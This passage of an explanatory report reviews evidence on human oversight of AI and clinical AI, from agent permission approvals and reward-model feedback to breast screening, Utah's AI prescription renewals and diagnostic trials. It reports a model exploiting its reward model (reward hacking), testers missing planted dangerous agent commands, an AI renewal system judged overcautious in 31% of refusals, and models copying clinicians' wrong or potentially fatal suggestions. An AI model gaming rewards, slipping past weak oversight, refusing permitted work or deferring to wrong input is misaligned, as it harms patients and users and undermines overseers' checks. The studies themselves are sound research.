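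This raised people's accuracy on the questions where the AI was least confident, by 10 percentage points for fact-finding, 25 for questions about long passages and 18 for very difficult academic questions. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think it didn't help there because the model broke down the topic of each conversation, while the raters needed to judge whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. The gains are uncertain because the comparison used 122 test questions from eight datasets.

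A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a problem with both splitting tasks and suggesting answers. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

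Groups with AI help showed much less of that potential. On the items Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups got 36.7% right, but groups that saw its three most likely answers got only 20.6% right. When groups split the task with Gemini, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong similarly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with AI help did better on the items the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference.

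They also tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human and AI ratings. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker had an advantage because it was clearly less accurate when less confident. Before relying on people to correct an AI, a developer would need to show that it can find the cases where those people are likely to be right.

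### Learning from small amounts of expert feedback

Sometimes experts can judge the work well but don't have time to judge enough of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to reduce the number of expert judgments needed. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments.

The expert first writes detailed comments on a sample of the model's work and gives each piece a score. A second model learns to imitate these assessments and then acts as the reward model. After a few hundred training steps, the expert assesses a fresh sample, and the reward model learns from those assessments too. These updates are needed to limit reward hacking.

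Ye and Benton compared the results with training directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 150,000 assessments for the stories.

| Task | How the reward model used the feedback | Share of the improvement recovered | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | In its instructions | up to 35% | 50 times |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, less feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times |
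| Stories | Fine-tuning, more feedback | 100% | 3 times |
| Experiment plans | In its instructions | about 35% | 30 times |
| Experiment plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

Putting the expert's feedback in the instructions did not help with the experiment plans, since a reward model without the expert's comments recovered 39%. The comments did matter in fine-tuning. When a reward model for the stories was trained only on the expert's scores, the writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps.

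The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger AI model, so the savings with real people are unknown. Even a twentyfold reduction would leave about 7,500 stories to assess, which would take a person 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. The method also assumes that the expert can recognise good work, so it wouldn't help with work that no expert can judge.

### What approval rates show about scrutiny

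People also supervise AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

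Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but interruptions don't directly measure scrutiny. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

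The same research covered other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't see any later checks in a customer's own systems.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many of them approve out of habit, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate. A user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same rate but, on average, stops only about one of the dangerous ones.

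Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want something different.

Planting requests that are known to be dangerous is a better way to measure scrutiny. A research company did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

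Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people can't be expected to stay alert when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the automatic check still let 11% through.

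## Where has AI taken over clinical work that people used to do?

AI has taken over parts of some clinical jobs, mainly checking large numbers of similar cases, most of which turn out to be normal. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where a large randomised trial used AI in place of most second readings. In a few other tasks, such as checking the eyes of people with diabetes, software can give the result without a clinician looking at the case. The US state of Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions.

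### Replacing the second radiologist

Double reading is useful because one radiologist may catch a cancer that the other misses. European guidelines recommend it, but several countries struggle to find enough experienced radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Screening 1,000 women this way takes about 2,000 readings, and typically only five or six of the women turn out to have cancer.

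The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to reduce the number of readings by radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program Transpara first scored each examination for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

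About 90% of the examinations went to just one radiologist each, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If 90 of every 100 examinations need one reading and the other 10 need two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of the 200 they would do if each were read twice. That is a 45% reduction, close to the measured 44%.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every examination. The trial therefore tested whether AI can replace the second reader for most women. It can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk examinations.

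*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
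| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the rate with AI was less than 20% higher than the rate without it. The rate with AI divided by the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the top of that interval was below 1.20.

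Passing this test doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 (no difference). The result is also compatible with an 18% increase, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The interval cancers in the AI group looked somewhat less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer had reached stage T2, which usually means a tumour more than 2 cm across (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

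The gain in sensitivity is clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed anyone.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The next screening round would probably have found some of them at a later stage, so finding them earlier would be a benefit. Others may have been harmless. Reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern. But as Sánchez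 points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also can't separate the effect of using AI to replace a reader from the effect of using it to help radiologists spot cancers. Removing a reader should, if anything, reduce the number of cancers found, so the extra detection probably came from the AI's help. Wrong prompts can also mislead radiologists, although the overall results include any harm from that.

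### What other screening studies add

In two other large studies, ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, screening with AI also detected at least as many cancers as screening without it. The two studies had different designs, so their results support different conclusions.

| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Every reader assessed the same women | Observational |
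| Women | 105,934 | about 55,000 | 463,094 |
| Radiologists reading each examination | One for about 90%, two for the rest | Two | Two |
| Change in cancers found with AI (95% interval) | +29% (9% to 51%) | +4% (0% to 9%), AI plus one radiologist | +18% (6% to 31%) |

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD as a landmark trial. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. An examination went to a consensus conference if the AI's score was above a set level, even when both radiologists had cleared it. This let the researchers work out what different combinations of readers would have found. AI plus one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls. AI alone found almost as many cancers as the two radiologists.

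"AI alone" still involved people, because radiologists at the consensus conference decided whether to recall the women it flagged. The design is good for comparing readers because they all saw the same mammograms. The design can't show how each combination would affect interval cancers, because if any reader found a woman's cancer, it was then diagnosed. It also can't show whether a radiologist reads differently when no colleague will look at the same mammogram. MASAI is better evidence on both points.

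PRAIM measured how AI performs in ordinary practice, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read each examination, and in the AI group at least one of them used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

The adjustment more than doubled the difference, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. It was needed because radiologists could see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal before choosing their software. Some read those with the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. They tested the new method on a comparison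 where AI should have made no difference, and it found almost none (0.8%). This makes the result more believable, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

PRAIM also gives only weak evidence that AI saves time. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. But they would probably have read the easy examinations faster anyway, and the researchers couldn't time the comparison group.

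*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort examinations, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Those studies predate MASAI's interval cancer results, which strengthen the case for AI as a second reader but don't change the conclusion about autonomy, because a radiologist read every mammogram in all three studies in the table. The autonomous mode for which Vara announced certification in September 2026 therefore goes beyond what PRAIM tested.

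### Results without a clinician

Eye screening software has been giving results on its own for longer. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can prevent blindness, so people with diabetes need regular checks even if they see well. Traditionally, an eye specialist or trained grader has examined the retina or photographs of it.

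In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens patients' eyes without a specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. In its main trial of 900 people, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Sánchez.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. With those figures, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer 84 of the 900 healthy people. A specialist would examine all 171 people referred and could correct the false alarms. Nobody would examine the other 829, so the 13 missed patients would wait until their next test unless they developed symptoms. A specialist might also have missed some of the 13, but the trial result doesn't show how many.

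In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray on its own if it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. Radiologists read the rest. The confidence threshold has to be very high for safety, which limits how much work such a system can take over. For example, if 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are normal and the software is confident enough to report a quarter of those, it handles 100 and radiologists still have to read 900.

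"Normal" is also a broader judgement for a chest X-ray than for a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, because the X-ray might show an infection, a tumour, a broken rib or an enlarged heart. Radiologists' reports often omit an enlarged heart, so a reference standard based on them is weaker. A hospital should therefore ask how the developer determined which X-rays in its tests were normal.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

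Renewing a prescription, unlike reading an image, results in a treatment. In January 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system, made by the company Doctronic, take part in this decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that only licensed professionals can normally prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract.

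A patient pays $4 and picks from a list of about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

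The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits. The AI may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It can't change the dose or renew controlled substances. It must pass a case to a physician if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a problem with the medicine. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician, in person or remotely. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance.

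The contract reduces physician review in three phases:

- In phase 1, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review them afterwards. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample.
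- In phase 3, physicians check a random sample.

Utah has since made it harder to leave phase 1. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the Utah Office of AI Policy must approve the move.

So far the programme has been much less autonomous than its publicity suggests. It was still in phase 1 seven months after launch, when Fierce Healthcare reported its early results. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. If the physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it, and at least one of the two agreed 97% of the time.

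The 97% agreement rate is flattering. The first physician accepted 91 of every 100 recommendations, and the second accepted about six of the other nine. The second physician apparently didn't recheck the 91, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. When the AI declined to renew a prescription, the physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases. Excess caution is a better mistake for a new system than the reverse, but it reduces the work saved.

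Agreement with physicians is also a weak test because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If an important test result is missing, the AI and the physician could agree on the wrong decision.

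Journalists obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, which give later figures. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Thirteen is about 2% of 600, but the true rate depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

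Judging by these numbers, full automation seems some way off for most medicines. If the new rule counts only renewals the AI completed, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by September.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either, according to its Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. A faster renewal could keep a patient from running out of medicine, but she might also miss a conversation in which her doctor would have noticed a change in her health. To weigh these effects, the state would need to compare patients who use the service with similar patients who don't.

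Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme to stop in spring 2026. Its chair told ABC News that members had learned of the launch from news reports. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported the board. State officials have since set up a working group with the board. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the programme as running. It also covers a draft state law, published on November 24, that would define "meaningful review". A licensed clinician would have to evaluate the AI's output for the individual patient before it took effect, and have the power to reject it. Checking only a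 sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time to judge each case would not count. Phase 1 could meet this definition, but phases 2 and 3 could not, so they would still need a special agreement with the state.

### Why these tasks came first

Each of these systems answers a narrow question. The retinopathy software decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist but does not look for every possible eye disease. Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew an existing prescription, which is much easier than choosing a treatment. A narrow question makes it possible to test the system on many similar cases.

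People can also check the answers in these tasks, though not equally well. Breast screening results can be compared with biopsies and cancer registries, and retinal photographs with experts' grades. Prescription renewals have the weakest standard so far, a physician's agreement, which doesn't show whether the patient stayed well. Utah would need to follow patients' blood tests, side effects and hospital visits to find out.

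Each system can also pass a difficult case to a person, but this protects patients only if the system detects the difficulty. A mammogram with a faint tumour may get a low score, and a patient may not know that her kidneys have started to fail. In MASAI, a radiologist could still catch such a mistake.

The software usually acts alone only when it finds that nothing needs to change, either because the image is normal or because the patient can continue with the same medicine. People still deal with most of the cases it flags, partly because it raises many false alarms. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that AI reading mammograms alone has a specificity of 92.4%, so it would flag about 76 of every 1,000 women without cancer. In MASAI, where radiologists decided whom to recall, they recalled 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer. Leaving the flagged cases to people avoids many unnecessary tests,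 but the software's most serious mistakes are then among the patients nobody examines.

Utah has begun to test AI in a broader role, authorising the company Nolla Health to use it to diagnose mild acne and start treatment, using only approved medicines applied to the skin. The Utah Office of AI Policy considers this riskier than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis or chosen the medicine.

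## When do a clinician and an AI decide better together than either alone?

Most clinical AI leaves the decision to a clinician, who can accept or ignore the model's advice. In trials of diagnosis and treatment planning, clinicians with a language model have often scored higher than clinicians without one, but they have rarely beaten the model alone. Together they can beat the model only if they make their mistakes on different cases and someone recognises which of them is right when they disagree.

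### The GPT-4 trials

Goh, Gallo and colleagues raised this question with a trial published in 2024. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, each describing a patient's history, examination and test results. They randomly assigned some of the physicians to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Physicians could earn up to 15 of the 19 points for each case by listing possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. The other four points were for the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

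Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Those with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who had access to it. One explanation for the small gain is inexperience, since about a third of the physicians had never used generative AI.

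A second randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning appeared in 2026, although Sánchez calls the first the only one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reused the first trial's vignettes and scoring with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician. The AI analysed the case, then produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the clinician's, with criticisms of both. The trial randomised 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to one of two workflows. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered with their usual sources, pasted their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised them.

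| | Mean score | Difference from usual sources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sources only | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, but the difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, its lead was 8.9 points, which was statistically significant. The AI alone had the highest average, but that average came from only 30 answers and did not differ significantly from the assisted doctors' scores.

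Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the 2024 result, because the unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. They may be right, but no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, and only 8% of the doctors were new to generative AI, so greater familiarity with chatbots could explain part of the gain. The trial also had no separate unaided group. The "usual sources" score comes from the AI-second doctors' first answers, so their 6.8-point improvement includes any gain from just looking at the case again.

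The AI made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and rose in 52.

### What the other trials add

Pooling the studies doesn't answer the question, because too few are comparable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, but only two could be combined for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect.

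In two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, the average gain was clearer, at 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). But the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new study's result, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Across three studies, the AI made no clear difference to the time taken (0.4 minutes longer on average, with an interval from about 4 minutes shorter to 5 minutes longer). In the studies that compared clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. Because of the search date, all of these studies used models released by mid-2025.

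Trials of treatment decisions have been more favourable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomised 92 physicians to answer open-ended questions about managing patients with or without GPT-4. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with an AI's help and 65% without it.

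A Google experiment found a larger gain. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had nine primary care physicians write management plans for 200 scenarios. When the physicians could review AI recommendations, the share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the plans omitted less. Google's Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the plans, although the team calibrated the grading against physicians' ratings. Measuring success by omissions favours a thorough assistant, and Bergamaschi and colleagues cite other work in which language models ordered more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, at a substantially higher projected cost.

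Whether a clinician and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone seems to depend on which one is better. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that collaboration improved results when people outperformed the model and made them worse when the model was better, according to epocrates. This is because a clinician who overrules a more accurate model without knowing when it is likely to be wrong will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Better models could therefore raise the scores of clinicians who use them while making it harder for those clinicians to improve on the model's own results.

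### Trials in live care

A vignette gives the doctor and the AI all the relevant facts, but in a clinic someone has to ask the right questions and order the right tests. Most research does not cover that work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

The main exception is a pair of studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult reads the notes as the officer types them and, without being asked, shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with it.

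Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial of almost the same tool, which used the model GPT-4o, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

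Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial gives no clear evidence of benefit or harm. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of those in the other group.

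The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for the AI to halve failures, which was a lot to expect in a clinic where most patients recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

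The officers' decisions did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the AI, both for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and running the model cost about four cents per patient.

The officers probably ignored a good deal of useful advice from the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. Some of the officers may have known things about the patient that weren't in the notes, or lacked the means to do what the AI suggested.

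### Why a second reader has to fail on different cases

A model can correct a clinician only on cases that the model gets right. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should therefore measure how often clinicians and the model err on the same cases, as well as how accurate the model is.

In an invented example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 8.0% of them, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. In total, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%.

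| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on this share of cases:

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or 0.71%

The clinician and the model are both wrong on 1.5% of cases, about 2.1 times the share expected if their errors were independent. The model is wrong on 7.5% of all cases, but on 15.8% (15 of 95) of the cases the clinician gets wrong. It is therefore less reliable on the cases where the clinician most needs help, though it could still correct 80 of the 95 errors.

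How many it does rescue depends on what happens when they disagree. In the table, exactly one of them is right in 140 cases. Always taking the clinician's answer leaves 95 errors, and always taking the model's leaves 75. Always choosing correctly between them would leave only the 15 errors they share. To beat the model alone, whoever decides has to pick the right answer in more than 80 of those 140 cases, or 57%. A coin toss would produce 85 errors, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the model alone. The assisted doctors in the GPT-4 trials also fell between the two.

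Clinicians and models are likely to make different errors. A clinician may be tired, or may overrate a diagnosis because of a patient seen last week. A model doesn't get tired, but it can invent facts or change its answer when the same information comes in a different order. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which the models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. On that evidence, a physician is a better check on a model than a second model is.

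But some cases are hard for both clinicians and AI. Suppose an elderly woman is having a heart attack and her only symptom is nausea. A doctor may miss it because most of the heart attacks they have seen involved chest pain, and a model may miss it because most of the descriptions it learned from mention chest pain. In mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Researchers found a similar problem in software in the 1980s, when they ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, as software engineers had hoped they would be.

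### Auditing the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital carry out a paired-error audit before it adopts a model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, scores both answers against a reference standard, and fills in the four cells of the table. It then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, since they may behave differently when they see its advice.

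The hospital also sets a limit in advance, which in the example is a shared-error rate 1.2 times what independence predicts, or about 0.86%. The observed rate of 1.5% has a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.5%, all of it above the limit, so the model fails. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital must check more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

Passing that test would require a very large audit. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, with the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 cases, and they would have to repeat the audit after any major change to the model.

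A limit based on the ratio can also reject the better of two models. Suppose a second model shares the same 15 errors with the clinician but makes only 15 others instead of 60. Its total error rate is 3%, so if its errors were independent of the clinician's, both would be wrong in 0.29% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5%, more than five times as many. The second model therefore has a much worse ratio than the first, although it correctly answers just as many of the cases the clinician gets wrong and gives 45 fewer wrong answers overall. The four counts are a better basis for the decision than the ratio. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has yet published these counts for clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

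### How independence is lost

Even if an audit finds that a clinician and a model rarely make the same mistakes, they can start to do so once they see each other's answers. Clinicians may defer to wrong advice, as physicians did in experiments that gave them deliberately wrong recommendations. A model can also change its answer to match the clinician's.

Everett and colleagues noticed this in their own trial and examined 58 cases, 29 from each workflow. When the AI answered second, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently. The sample is small and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to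 chance.

This kind of agreement is misleading as well as unhelpful. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees it on the AI's list may take that as confirmation, even though the AI listed it only because the doctor had listed it first.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on newer models. They gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first analysed a case alone. It then saw the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The clinician's list included the correct diagnosis in the expert version but not in the misleading version, where the next steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

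The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after seeing the expert's list, and 5.4 points less often after seeing the misleading one. The gain is larger but matters less to a patient, because in those cases the clinician already had the right diagnosis and the model may have copied it. The loss occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and needs the model to find it.

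The effect of the misleading list varied widely by model. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points. GPT-5's score fell by 10.4 points with reasoning turned off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggestions clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at their high settings.

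These results are relevant to the Kenyan trial because AI Consult used GPT-4o and read notes that already contained the officer's diagnosis. Its task was to look for faults in the notes, which may have made it less likely to agree. But the 1,000 outputs that experts reviewed for safety were all red alerts, so the review couldn't measure how often AI Consult gave a green signal to a wrong diagnosis.

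Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce the effect of a clinician's misleading input on a model. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered some of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried. They also ran each model 20 times on a case and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. Withholding the clinician's answer would remove its influence entirely, which neither method does.

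### Ways of combining the two

A hospital can choose who answers first, whether they see each other's answers, and what happens when they disagree. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, then AI | 688 seconds per vignette; 11 minutes per visit in Kenya, with or without AI | Randomised trials with vignettes and in live care |
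| AI first, then clinician | 631 seconds per vignette | Randomised trial with vignettes |
| Both answer without seeing the other's answer | The clinician's full unaided time, plus time to compare | Breast screening |
| A second clinician decides disagreements | A further assessment of each disputed case | Breast screening; not yet tested in the form Amoei and colleagues propose |

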